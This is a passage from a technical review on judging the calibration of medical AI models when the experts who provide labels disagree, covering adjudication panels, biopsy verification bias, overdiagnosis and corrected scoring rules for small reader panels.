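They address this by modeling how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, which did better than the older methods on three real grading tasks. This requires more estimates, because ten judges form 45 pairs and the tendency to vote together may differ between ill and healthy patients. No method of this kind can do much to correct an error that everyone makes. In Silva-Clavería and colleagues' study, all four dermatologists diagnosed basal cell carcinoma in 91 lesions that were later biopsied. Three of the lesions turned out to be something else, but the votes on them were the same as the votes on the other 88.

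### Hard cases

Doctors who never trained together will still make mistakes on the same cases if some cases are harder to diagnose. Suppose each doctor is right on 98% of easy cases and 62% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, for an overall accuracy of 80%. If one doctor gets a case wrong, it is almost certainly a hard one, so the chance that a second doctor also gets it wrong rises from 20% to 36%.

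Hard cases also undermine the correction formula, which assumes that a labeller's error rates are the same at every level of predicted risk. Suppose the doctors' overall error rate is 10%, but they make only 2% errors on the patients to whom a model gives a 90% risk, because those patients have obvious signs of disease. If 90% of them are ill, as the model predicts, the doctors will call 88.4% ill, so the uncorrected test is off by only 1.6 points. Correcting for 10% errors changes 88.4% to 98%, which makes a calibrated model look 8 points underconfident, a larger error than leaving the labels uncorrected.

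Hanada and Futami also tested their method on real human errors, where neither assumption was sure to hold. They used a collection of everyday photographs, each labelled by three people, and a model that estimates the probability that a photograph shows an animal rather than a vehicle. An earlier study had found that the labelling errors in this collection depended on the image.

| | ECE against the average vote | ECE against the reference labels | Corrected ECE, from votes alone |
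|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Recalibrated to the average vote | 0.5% | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| Recalibrated to corrected labels | 4.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Recalibrating to the votes seemed to remove most of the calibration error, but the error measured against the reference labels doubled. The corrected ECE closely tracked the true ECE without using any reference labels. This is good evidence that the method can work when its assumptions are somewhat violated. It is weaker evidence about medicine, where two dermatologists who miss the same melanoma more often do so for a shared reason. People who mistake an animal for a vehicle have probably clicked carelessly, and careless clicks are close to independent.

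### When there is no truth to infer

The approach assumes that each case has one correct answer. Hanada and Futami state explicitly that disagreement must reflect imperfect measurement rather than equally valid alternatives. Where pathologists dispute the definition of a category, as on the border between atypia and DCIS, the method still returns a probability even though there is no single correct answer for it to refer to.

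Suppose that six of ten pathologists use a low threshold for diagnosing DCIS and four use a high one, and that each group applies its threshold with perfect consistency. On every slide between the two thresholds, the vote is 6 to 4 for DCIS. Because the six agree with one another on every slide, the Dawid–Skene method would treat their threshold as the truth, give DCIS a probability of almost 100% on the disputed slides, and estimate that the other four miss some cases of DCIS. If four pathologists had used the low threshold and six the high one, the method would give atypia a probability of almost 100% on the same slides.

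*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes this in ratings of whether AI conversations were safe. The Dawid–Skene method treated legitimate minority opinions as rater error and put nearly all the probability on "unsafe". More elaborate versions can allow for groups of raters with different habits, but they still assume that each item has a single true answer.

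## Do adjudication panels and later outcomes settle the diagnosis?

Methods like Dawid and Skene's can only reinterpret votes experts have already cast. A developer who wants a better answer key can also gather new evidence, either by having the experts discuss the cases they disagree on or by waiting for a biopsy result or another outcome.

### How adjudication works

In adjudication, experts first read each case separately. If they agree, their answer becomes the label. If they disagree, either another expert (usually a more senior one) decides, or the original readers discuss their reasons until they all agree.

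Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied the second procedure in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, then reviewed every image they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. The consensus differed from their original majority grade on 113 images and was more severe on 97 of them. Of the 125 images with a consensus grade of mild disease, the majority had originally graded 58 as healthy. Of the 210 with a consensus grade of moderate or worse, the majority had missed 25, or 11.9%.

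The share of images with at least mild retinopathy is therefore 14.6% by majority vote and 18.5% by consensus. A model whose probabilities averaged 18.5% would match the consensus rate but look almost 4 percentage points too high against the majority vote.

Krause and colleagues measured AUC rather than calibration. These are their results for detecting moderate or worse disease.

| Model | AUC against the majority | AUC against the consensus |
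|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The final model ranks patients equally well by either key, though its probabilities could still fit one key better than the other.

Sharper images improved detection of mild or worse disease much more when the model was scored against the consensus than against the majority. The AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but by only about 0.01 against the majority. This is probably because the smallest signs of retinopathy are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that may cover a single pixel in the blurrier images and about seven in the sharper ones. If the model spots a microaneurysm that most of the specialists missed, scoring against the majority counts its correct answer as an error.

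Adjudication takes a lot of specialists' time, but developers don't have to adjudicate every image. Krause and colleagues used consensus grades for the test images and for 3,737 images that they tuned the model on, but left the ordinary labels on the 1.67 million training images.

### Which errors discussion removes

A retina specialist also reviewed 193 images on which the consensus differed from the majority vote of three ophthalmologists outside the panel. The ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms in 36% of them. In another 20%, the disagreement was over artefacts, such as dust on the lens, that can look like disease. In 16%, it was over whether a red spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can change the grade from mild to moderate. These corrections can't be credited to discussion alone, because the panel members were also more specialized than the ophthalmologists.

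Other disagreements arose because the grading scale was imprecise. For example, it was unclear from its definitions whether certain images with many haemorrhages counted as moderate or severe. The specialists resolved many of their disputes by agreeing on more precise definitions. All three said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors do in everyday practice, so a model calibrated to their consensus may not predict what a patient's own doctor would say.

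When a panel settles on a definition, another panel may choose a different one. Some of the specialists looked for signs of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, over a wider area than others did. The panel settled on the narrower area for the test images, but Krause and colleagues had used the wider one for the tuning images. A model calibrated for macular oedema on the tuning images would tend to overestimate its probability on the test images, even if every label were correct under the definition used for it.

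### Would a second panel reach the same verdict?

Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested this by giving the same 1,100 chest X-rays to two separate panels. Three radiologists from each panel first read every X-ray alone. They then discussed their disagreements anonymously in writing for up to two rounds, and a majority vote settled any that remained. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

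| Finding | Two single radiologists | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy patch in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

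The panels resolved 88% of their internal disagreements within two rounds, but this often didn't bring the two panels closer together. Readers disagreed about whether one film showed a small pneumothorax, and after discussion one panel agreed it was present while the other agreed it was absent. Agreement between the panels on nodules even fell, because the second panel tended to answer "hedge" where the first answered "absent", and the researchers counted "hedge" as positive.

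After discussion, the second panel also reported disease more often than the first. For each of opacity, oedema and nodules, it called 50 to 66 more films positive, or about 5% to 6% of all films. A model calibrated to the first panel would therefore give probabilities that were, on average, about 5 to 6 percentage points too low for the second. Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth, because the patients had no CT scans to check against.

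Panels agree much more closely about diabetic retinopathy. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared grades from four online panels of retina specialists with grades from an in-person procedure and found kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. Retinopathy has an established severity scale, while radiologists have to decide for themselves how faint a shadow can be and still count as a nodule.

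Personalities can also sway a panel. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, recorded three technologists discussing which stage of sleep a patient was in throughout an overnight recording. The discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant members or those who seemed most expert. The researchers therefore hid the experts' identities in their online system. Steiner and Shetty (2019), in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, report that Google's chest X-ray team did the same to limit the influence of seniority.

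Whoever comments first can influence the others even when names are hidden. In Duggan and colleagues' system, each radiologist could see the labels and comments that colleagues had already left. The order was random in every round, so nobody always went first, but the first comment on a film could still have changed the verdict. We can't tell from the results how often that happened, or how often a radiologist gave in simply because two colleagues disagreed with her.

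In the sleep study, settling one disagreement also sometimes settled a run of later ones in the same recording. Mistakes in adjudicated labels can therefore cluster, and 1,000 such labels may provide less information than 1,000 independent ones. Some disagreements also persisted among the 4,543 cases that 36 experts adjudicated online. Dropping such cases makes the test easier, so a model may look better calibrated than it is.

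### Is an adjudicator just one more opinion?

Elangovan and colleagues argue that when two doctors disagree and a third decides, the third doctor's label is "simply another expert's opinion". A different adjudicator might have decided the other way, so the label shouldn't count as certain.

If an adjudicator comes from the same pool as the first two readers and reads the image independently, using her to settle their disagreements gives the same label as a majority vote of three. So if 70% of dermatologists would call a lesion malignant, the final label is "malignant" 78% of the time.

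The adjudicator might do better if she were more skilled than the others, but she might already have voted. In Cino and colleagues' study of difficult skin images, the most experienced of the six dermatologists gave an extra reading to prevent ties, so that dermatologist's judgement counted twice.

The argument is weaker when the experts talk to each other, because discussion can add information that the votes lack. Suppose each radiologist has a 40% chance of noticing a faint rib fracture, but everyone recognizes it once a colleague points it out. A majority vote of three finds 35% of such fractures, less than the 40% that one radiologist finds alone. A panel that talks finds 78%, because only one member has to notice the fracture.

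The chest X-ray panels behaved much like this. If any radiologist marked a fracture, the others generally agreed once they looked again. Counting a fracture as present when at least one of the three had reported it gave an alpha of 0.75 between panels, as high as discussion gave. So when one radiologist in three reports a fracture, the probability of a fracture may be far higher than the 33% vote share. On another film, two of three radiologists thought the heart was a normal size until the third measured its width against that of the chest and convinced them.

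A panel's reasons can also help people outside it. Huang (2020), in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, gave ten non-specialist eye-care professionals feedback on the difficult cases they had got wrong. Some also saw the specialists' discussions of those cases, which improved their understanding. The sample was small, but the result is hard to explain if an adjudicated label is only one more vote.

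Elangovan and colleagues' objection still holds when no one on the panel can point to something the others missed. If three radiologists all see the same faint shadow and differ only over whether to call it a nodule, we learn from their consensus only what those three agreed to call it. A developer can give a sample of cases to a second panel to learn which findings are like fractures and which are like nodules.

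### Evidence from outside the panel

Experts who discuss a photograph can't learn more than it shows. Outcomes can add evidence that doesn't depend on how the experts read the image. In Cino and colleagues' study, biopsies exposed mistakes that the dermatologists shared and that voting could not have revealed. Follow-up can show whether a shadow on a lung grows, and a patient can say whether her knee hurts.

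Interpreting a later outcome often requires opinion too. Pathologists disagree most about borderline biopsies, such as those showing breast atypia, so biopsy results are least reliable for the cases that most need settling. Response to treatment is also often ambiguous. A rash that clears up after steroid cream could have been eczema, contact dermatitis or something that would have gone away anyway.

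A CT scan shows far more than an X-ray, but it may not remove the need for a panel. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) describes a test in which radiologists used CT to establish whether each patient had any of seven abnormalities. They then judged, again as a matter of opinion, whether each one was visible on the patient's X-ray.

Having a nodule and having one that is visible on the X-ray are different targets. Suppose CT finds nodules in 10 of 100 patients, and the radiologists judge that 6 of those 10 patients have a nodule visible on the X-ray. A model that gives each patient a 10% probability is calibrated for having a nodule, but 4 percentage points too high for having a visible one. Counting only visible nodules is a fairer test of a model that is given only the X-ray, but the patient wants to know whether she has a nodule,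 visible or not.

### When only suspicious patients get a biopsy

Doctors don't biopsy every mole, and the ones they do biopsy aren't typical. The resulting error, called verification bias, can badly distort a calibration test.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 lesions a 10% probability of melanoma, and 100 of them are melanomas. Dermatologists, who can also examine the patients and ask whether a mole has changed, biopsy 80 of the melanomas and 120 of the harmless moles.

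| How the developer handles lesions without a biopsy | Apparent share of melanomas | How the model looks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 80 of 200 (40%) | 30 points too low |
| Counts them as harmless | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 2 points too high |
| Knows the truth about all of them | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | Calibrated |

A developer who tested the model only on biopsied lesions and then recalibrated it would raise its 10% predictions to 40%, and more biopsies of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

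The bias arises because the dermatologists choose which lesions to biopsy using information that the model doesn't have. If they used only the model's probability, the biopsied lesions with a 10% probability would be typical of all lesions with that probability, and the test would be fair.

The developer can correct for this by checking a random sample of the lesions that nobody biopsied. If 200 of those 800 lesions get a biopsy or a long follow-up, about 5 will be melanomas. Each sampled lesion represents 4 unbiopsied ones, so the estimated total is 80 + 5 × 4 = 100 melanomas, which is correct. The estimate is rough, since the sample could easily contain 3 melanomas or 8 by chance, and patients may object to a biopsy of a mole that looks harmless.

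### When treatment changes the outcome

Judging a model by what later happens to patients causes another problem, because doctors treat the ones who seem to be in danger. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients with an infection a 40% chance of developing sepsis if untreated. Their doctors prescribe antibiotics that halve the risk, and 20 of them develop sepsis. The model's predictions look 20 points too high. If the developer lowers them to 20%, doctors might decide that similar patients don't need antibiotics, and 40 in 100 would develop sepsis.

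A biopsy taken before treatment avoids this problem, because the treatment can't have affected the tissue. But once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can find out whether it would ever have harmed the patient.

### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Some tumours meet the pathologist's definition of cancer but would never cause symptoms or death. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, which differs from a false positive, where the patient has no cancer. Screening is especially prone to overdiagnosis because slow-growing tumours remain detectable without symptoms for longer than fast-growing ones, so screening has more chances to find them.

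Adewole Adamson, a dermatologist, and Gilbert Welch, who studies cancer screening, argue that this undermines biopsy as an answer key for AI. In the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, they discuss a Google system that reads mammograms and was trained on pathologists' labels. Such a system may find ever subtler abnormalities, which would lead to more biopsies and more diagnoses of harmless cancers. "Machine learning cannot solve the gold-standard problem, but it could further expose it," they wrote in a medical journal article quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician viewpoint*.

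A model can therefore be calibrated to the wrong event. Suppose it gives each of 100 women a 90% probability of breast cancer, and pathologists find cancer in 90 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated to the biopsy results. But if 30 of those cancers would never have caused harm, the probability of a harmful cancer is only 60%.

Adamson and Welch want a diverse panel of pathologists to examine every biopsy used for training and classify it as unanimously cancer, unanimously not cancer, or disputed. Doctors could then consider milder treatment for the disputed cases. They also say patients should be more optimistic if the pathologists disagreed. That is plausible, but only follow-up could show how much milder the disputed cancers are.

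This target would depend on the size of the panel, as majority labels do. If 95% of pathologists would call a biopsy cancer, a panel of three will disagree 14% of the time and a panel of ten 40% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how common overdiagnosis is, partly because nobody can observe it in a patient who has had treatment. They estimate it by comparing the number of cancers found with the number expected without screening. Kopans (2016), in *New NEJM paper offers rehash on "overdiagnosis"*, objects that Welch's estimate for breast cancer rests on a guess that cases would have risen by 0.25% a year even without screening.

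Such a guess can decide how much overdiagnosis is estimated. If annual cases rose from 100 to 130 over 30 years of screening, growth of 0.25% a year that would have happened without screening would explain only 8 of the 30 extra cases and leave 22 as possible overdiagnosis. Growth of 1% a year would explain all 30.

The dispute has since spread to cancers in younger adults. KevinMD's *The myth of cancer overdiagnosis* (2026) responds to a report that eight cancers had become more common in Americans under 50 with no matching rise in deaths. That pattern could mean that doctors are finding more harmless cancers, or that dangerous cancers are increasing while treatment improves. A developer who wants to calibrate a model to harmful cancers has no agreed reference labels for either age group.

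### What patients' own reports can show

Patients' reports can reveal something every expert has missed. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee, a wearing down of the joint, on a standard scale developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Many researchers concluded that the extra pain had causes outside the knee, such as stress.

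In 2021, a team of computer scientists and economists trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their knee X-rays, without using radiologists' grades as labels. They trained it on 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average.

| Patients compared | Remaining gap in pain | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
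| All patients | 10.6 points | – |
| Patients with the same radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Patients with the same network score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The X-rays evidently contained signs of painful disease that the grades left out. The network also predicted pain better than the grades did within racial groups, so it hadn't simply learned to recognize patients' race. It did need varied training data, because versions trained without any Black patients explained much less of the gap.

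Better agreement among the radiologists wouldn't have solved the problem, because they could have agreed on every knee's grade and still missed whatever the scale omits.

Pain is still an imperfect standard for judging a diagnosis, because it depends on much besides the knee. The network's predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers couldn't tell which features of the X-rays the network used. The study shows the value of training on a different target, but it didn't test calibration, because the network predicted a pain score rather than the probability of a disease.

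### Cases chosen because the answer is known

Tests of language models often use published cases, including those from case conferences, where a physician reasons through a patient's history before a colleague reveals the diagnosis. Journals choose these cases partly because their answers are unusually reliable, so patients whose illness nobody explained rarely appear.

This selection can make a well-calibrated model look underconfident. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its top diagnosis for each of 100 patients in a clinic, and is correct for 80 of them. Tests eventually confirm a diagnosis for 60 patients, and the model is correct for 54 of those (90%). The other 40 have vaguer illnesses that no test settles, and it is correct for 26 of those (65%). A journal could publish only the 60 confirmed cases, so a test on published cases would suggest that the model's confidence should be 90%, which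 is 10 points too high for the clinic's patients overall.

Journals also favour rare diseases, which can push the error the other way. Suppose a patient's symptoms fit two diseases equally well, one of them 20 times as common as the other. A model calibrated for the clinic should give the common disease 95%. If the rare one is the answer in half of such published cases, the model will look overconfident by 45 percentage points. Without knowing how the editors chose the cases, a developer can't tell whether a test on them overstates or understates the model's calibration error.

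Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, describes a study that tried to avoid part of this problem. The researchers tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which newer models have since superseded, on published cases and on the unedited records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. Two doctors who didn't know which answers came from the model judged its answers to be as good as or better than those of the attending physicians at each of three stages of care.

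Real records reflect ordinary practice better than polished cases, which Narang notes can exaggerate a model's performance. But 76 patients are too few to test calibration well. If a developer sorted them into four equal bins by confidence, each bin would hold 19 patients, and a model that was right 80% of the time could easily score 70% or 90% in any one bin by chance.

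## How can calibration be measured with only a few expert labels per case?

A vote share is a good estimate of the expert distribution when 50 or 100 people have labelled each case, as in CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI. Medical test sets typically have only two to five readings per case, because specialists' time is expensive. With three readers, the vote share for a diagnosis can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If half of all experts would choose that diagnosis, the vote share will be off by about 17 points or more.

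Even fewer labels may be usable. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) draws on a public collection with 716 cases that three dermatologists reviewed. All three considered the photographs clear enough to grade in 318 of them. The researchers had to reconstruct which dermatologist had given which diagnoses, and could do so for only 78 of those cases. The dermatologists were less confident and listed more diagnoses on these 78 cases than on the 240 that the researchers left out.

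Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues point out in *Discrepancy Ratio* that most early research on noisy labels dealt with training and left open how to test a model when experts disagree.

### Comparing probabilities with votes case by case

Because ECE only checks averages over groups of cases, Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare a model's probabilities $p_k$ with the vote shares $v_k$ on each case:

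- **Distance** is half the sum of the absolute differences, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - v_k|$. It runs from 0 to 1.
- **Entropy difference** is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the votes. A negative number means that the model is more certain than the experts are united.
- **Ranking agreement** is the share of cases on which the model puts all the diagnoses in the same order as the votes do.

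Suppose a very large panel splits 70% for a harmless mole, 20% for a keratosis and 10% for melanoma.

| Model's probabilities (mole, keratosis, melanoma) | Distance | Entropy difference | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 60%, 10%, 30% | 0.20 | +0.10 | No |
| 98%, 1.5%, 0.5% | 0.28 | −0.69 | Yes |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 0.60 | 0 | No |

The last model has exactly the right entropy but the wrong diagnosis, so the entropy difference is not enough on its own. The third model ranks the diagnoses correctly but is far too confident. Distance detects both mistakes. It is the largest error the model makes in the probability of any group of diagnoses. For example, the second model gives the two benign diagnoses a combined probability of 70%, although 90% of experts would choose one of them.

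Baan and colleagues looked at individual cases in ChaosNLI and found that temperature scaling reduced both the number on which RoBERTa was badly wrong and the number on which it was almost exactly right. The ECE did not show this effect. RoBERTa's average entropy difference went from −0.26 to +0.12, so the model went from too certain to too uncertain. Its ranking agreement, which temperature scaling can't affect, stayed at 62%.

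To see what a good result would look like, Baan and colleagues built two artificial classifiers, each giving the vote shares of 20 people drawn from the 100 who had answered. The two had nearly identical spreads of errors, and RoBERTa's errors were much larger, with or without temperature scaling. The artificial classifiers had a slight advantage because their 20 votes were among the 100 they were compared with.

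### Distance rewards the wrong answer

Baan and colleagues' distance is not a proper scoring rule when panels are small, although they call it one. When a single expert labels each case, the distance equals the penalty $|p - y|$. If 70% of experts would say "melanoma", a model then gets the lowest average penalty by predicting 100% instead of 70%.

More readers change which wrong answer scores best.

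| Readers per case | Forecast with the lowest expected distance | Its expected distance | Expected distance of an honest 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.300 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.290 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.195 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.167 | 0.173 |

The best forecast changes with the number of readers because the average distance is lowest at the median of the possible vote shares, and with few readers that median can be far from 70%. With 100 readers the median is 70%, so the flaw hardly affects Baan and colleagues' results. The average squared difference avoids this problem because it is lowest at the mean of the possible vote shares, which is 70% for a panel of any size.

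The other two measures are also unreliable with small panels. Experts who split 70 to 30 have an entropy of 0.61, but the votes of two such experts have an average entropy of only 0.29, because two people often agree by chance. With five experts, the average is 0.49. A perfect model would look too uncertain, so a developer might make it overconfident in response. For the ranking measure, Baan and colleagues leave open how to handle ties. With five readers and eleven possible diagnoses, at least six diagnoses get no votes, so every case has a tie.

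### Subtracting the error that comes from small panels

Mimori and colleagues show how to remove a fault that the squared difference still has. Suppose 70% of experts would call a lesion melanoma, a model gives melanoma a probability of 70%, and two randomly chosen experts read the lesion. The vote share for melanoma can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the model always appears wrong even though its probability is correct. Its squared error for each diagnosis averages 0.105.

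In general, a panel of $n$ readers adds $q(1-q)/n$ to the squared error, where $q$ is the share of all experts who favour the diagnosis. Nobody knows $q$, but Mimori and colleagues prove that one can subtract an estimate based on the vote share $v$ and get the right answer on average:

$$\text{corrected squared error} = (v - p)^2 - \frac{v(1-v)}{n-1}.$$

For the perfect model and two readers, it works out like this.

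| Votes for melanoma | How often | Squared error | Correction | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 49% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 of 2 | 42% | 0.04 | 0.25 | −0.21 |
| 0 of 2 | 9% | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| **Average** | | **0.105** | **0.105** | **0** |

A model that gave the same lesion a probability of 90% would have an average squared error of 0.145. Subtracting 0.105 leaves 0.04, which is the square of its true error of 20 percentage points.

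With two readers, the corrected error is the product of their differences from the model's probability. If that probability is 0.7 and the readers split, for instance, the product is 0.3 × −0.7 = −0.21. If both readers tend to differ from the model in the same direction, the product is positive on average, and the model is probably wrong. If their differences are pure chance, positive and negative products cancel. The formula needs at least two readers because a single reading is not enough to distinguish chance from a real error.

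Mimori and colleagues checked this on artificial cases with a model whose predictions were the true probabilities. The uncorrected error stayed well above zero, while the corrected error was much closer to zero, even with two labels per case. Adding cases would have made the uncorrected estimate more precise but no closer to the correct value.

The correction depends only on the votes, so it never changes which of two models does better on the same test set. It matters when judging the size of an error or comparing results across test sets. Without it, the perfect model above would have an error of 0.105 at a hospital that used two readers and 0.042 at one that used five.

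The corrected error also makes real differences easier to see. Mimori and colleagues tested a network on blood cells from patients with myelodysplastic syndrome, which laboratory technologists had sorted into 22 types. Averaging the network's predictions over slightly altered copies of each image lowered its ordinary Brier score from 0.252 to 0.246, or about 2%, and its corrected error from 0.0435 to 0.0378, or 13%. Most of the Brier score came from disagreement among the technologists, which no model could have removed.

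The corrected error is noisy, though. With 500 lesions like the one above and two readings of each, a perfect model could easily get a corrected error of 0.019 per diagnosis by chance, and so appear to be typically off by 14 points. Spreading the same 1,000 readings over 200 lesions, with five readers each, would halve the chance error. More readers on fewer cases is therefore better here, the opposite of the advice for fitting a temperature, because the corrected error depends on pairs of readings of the same case, and five readers supply ten pairs.

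Calibration over groups of cases is easier to measure because one reader per case is enough. Mimori and colleagues derive a similar correction for the squared gap between the predicted and observed rates in each bin. If a model correctly gives 50 lesions a 70% chance of a "melanoma" reading, and one expert reads each, the observed share will typically differ from 70% by 6.5 percentage points by chance. On average, the correction subtracts the square of this chance error. Here, adding patients does help, because the chance error shrinks as the number of cases in each bin grows.

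### Will two readers disagree?

A hospital that wants to send difficult cases for a second opinion needs to know how likely two of its doctors are to disagree. If $q_k$ is the fraction of experts who would choose diagnosis $k$, that probability is $1 - \sum_k q_k^2$. For a 70 to 30 split, it is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 42%.

Even calibrated model probabilities don't show how often experts disagree, so putting them into the same formula can give a wrong prediction, and temperature scaling can make it worse. Suppose experts unanimously call 80 of 100 lesions melanoma and the other 20 moles, and a network gives every lesion a 95% chance of melanoma. The experts never disagree, but the formula predicts that two of them will disagree 9.5% of the time. If temperature scaling corrects the network's confidence to 80%, the predicted disagreement rises to 32%.

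Mimori and colleagues observed this effect. In one test, they blended pairs of everyday photographs and simulated the readers' labels. Temperature scaling reduced the network's calibration error for the labels from 0.109 to 0.069, but raised its error for disagreement from 0.254 to 0.331.

Their remedy adds a number $\alpha$ for each image, which describes how closely the expert distribution is likely to match the model's probabilities. A high $\alpha$ means that experts probably split in about the proportions the model gives. A low one means that they probably agree with each other, though the model doesn't know on what. The predicted chance of disagreement becomes

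$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}\left(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\right).$$

If the model gives melanoma a 50% probability, the chance that two readers disagree is 45% when $\alpha$ is 9 and about 5% when $\alpha$ is 0.1. A small addition to the network learns $\alpha$ from cases with several readings. On the blood cells, this addition reduced the calibration error for disagreement from 0.063 to 0.041, and to 0.026 when combined with temperature scaling.

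Such predictions can be tested by counting the pairs of readers who disagree. If five readers split 3 to 2, 6 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, so the observed rate for that case is 60%. Putting the vote shares into the formula above would give 48%. That method underestimates disagreement on average because it also pairs each reader with herself. The cases are then binned by predicted disagreement, as for an ordinary reliability diagram.

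The same $\alpha$ determines how much to update the prediction after the first reading. If the model gives melanoma a 50% probability and a dermatologist then says "melanoma", the chance that a second dermatologist will agree rises to 55% when $\alpha$ is 9 and to 95% when it is 0.1. On the blood cells, updating on one technologist's label in this way cut the corrected error from 0.0435 to 0.0354.

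All of these methods assume that each case's readers are a random draw from the pool. Mimori and colleagues warn about tests in which the same two experts, with different habits, read every case. If one calls every borderline lesion a melanoma and the other calls every one a mole, they disagree on 100% of those lesions, while two random draws from an evenly divided pool would disagree on only 50%. For a model that gives those lesions a 50% chance of melanoma, the corrected squared error is then −0.25, although a true squared error cannot be negative. A clearly negative result over a large test set is a sign that the readers were not a random sample.

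### When doctors give a ranked list

Dermatologists often rank several possible diagnoses, which gives a developer more information than a single vote, but most evaluations discard the extra information. Rikhye and colleagues, for example, counted their model as right if its first three diagnoses included the panel's top one. Stutz and colleagues show what this can hide in their study of uncertain answer keys. Six dermatologists assessed one patient's photographs as follows.

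| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical mole | – |
| 3 | Haemangioma | Melanoma, mole or bruising | – |
| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag | – | – |
| 5 | Melanoma | – | – |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Mole |

A haemangioma is a harmless growth of blood vessels. With the usual weights (1, 1/2 and 1/3 by rank, and full weight for ties), it scores 3.5 points to melanoma's 3.3. A conventional answer key would therefore list only haemangioma, and a model would count as right even if its three suggestions left out melanoma, which five of the six dermatologists had mentioned.

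Stutz and colleagues replace the single answer with a range of answers that the lists could support:

1. Use a statistical model to work out which sets of probabilities for the 419 conditions are consistent with the dermatologists' lists.
2. Draw one such set at random for every case, and take the most probable condition as the answer.
3. Score the AI model against those answers.
4. Repeat 1,000 times, and report the average score and how much it varies.

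They tried two statistical models for the first step. One treats the usual weights as a best guess and adds random variation around them. The other, the Plackett–Luce model, treats each doctor's ranking as a series of conditions drawn from a bag without being put back. If the probabilities for the first draw are 50% for haemangioma, 30% for melanoma and 20% for a mole, the chance that a doctor ranks them in that order is 0.5 × (0.3 / 0.5) = 30%.

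For the patient above, one AI model's three suggestions omitted melanoma. They included the answer in 70% of the Plackett–Luce draws and 52% of the draws from the other statistical model. A second AI model listed both haemangioma and melanoma, and its suggestions included the answer in 100% and 99% of the draws, respectively. The two AI models would have scored equally well against the conventional key.

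In at least a quarter of cases, the most probable condition changed noticeably often from draw to draw. Overall accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points, enough to change which of two similar models looks better. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk helped, but many cases still had no clear risk level. This undermines the common practice of reporting a model's accuracy on high-risk cases, because the panel often can't say which cases are high-risk.

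The width of the range depends on a setting that the data does not determine. Stutz and colleagues call it reliability, meaning how far to trust the dermatologists. Suppose five readers split 3 to 2 for melanoma. In the simpler of the two statistical models, melanoma ranks first in 69% of draws if the reliability is 5, and in 92% if it is 50. Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of reliability values rather than choosing one, so a reader can't treat the spread as an ordinary margin of error. The spread also leaves out the chance variation from which patients were in the test.

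They applied the method to accuracy rather than calibration. Their second step would need to change for calibration, because keeping only the most probable condition reintroduces the problem with majority labels, at least when reliability is high. A developer can instead draw each case's answer in proportion to the sampled probabilities, as in Monte Carlo conformal prediction, and compute the ECE or Brier score from those answers.

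### Reporting results by level of agreement

A model's average score mixes cases on which experts agree with cases on which they don't. Elangovan and colleagues show how much this can obscure. If a share $a$ of experts choose the majority diagnosis, another expert from the same pool will match it with probability $a$, so her expected accuracy is also $a$. On 100 cases where experts split 60 to 40, she has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more. On 100 cases with 90% agreement, the chance is over 99%. Someone who flips a coin between two diagnoses would score 50% on average on both sets, close to the expert's expected 60% on the first.

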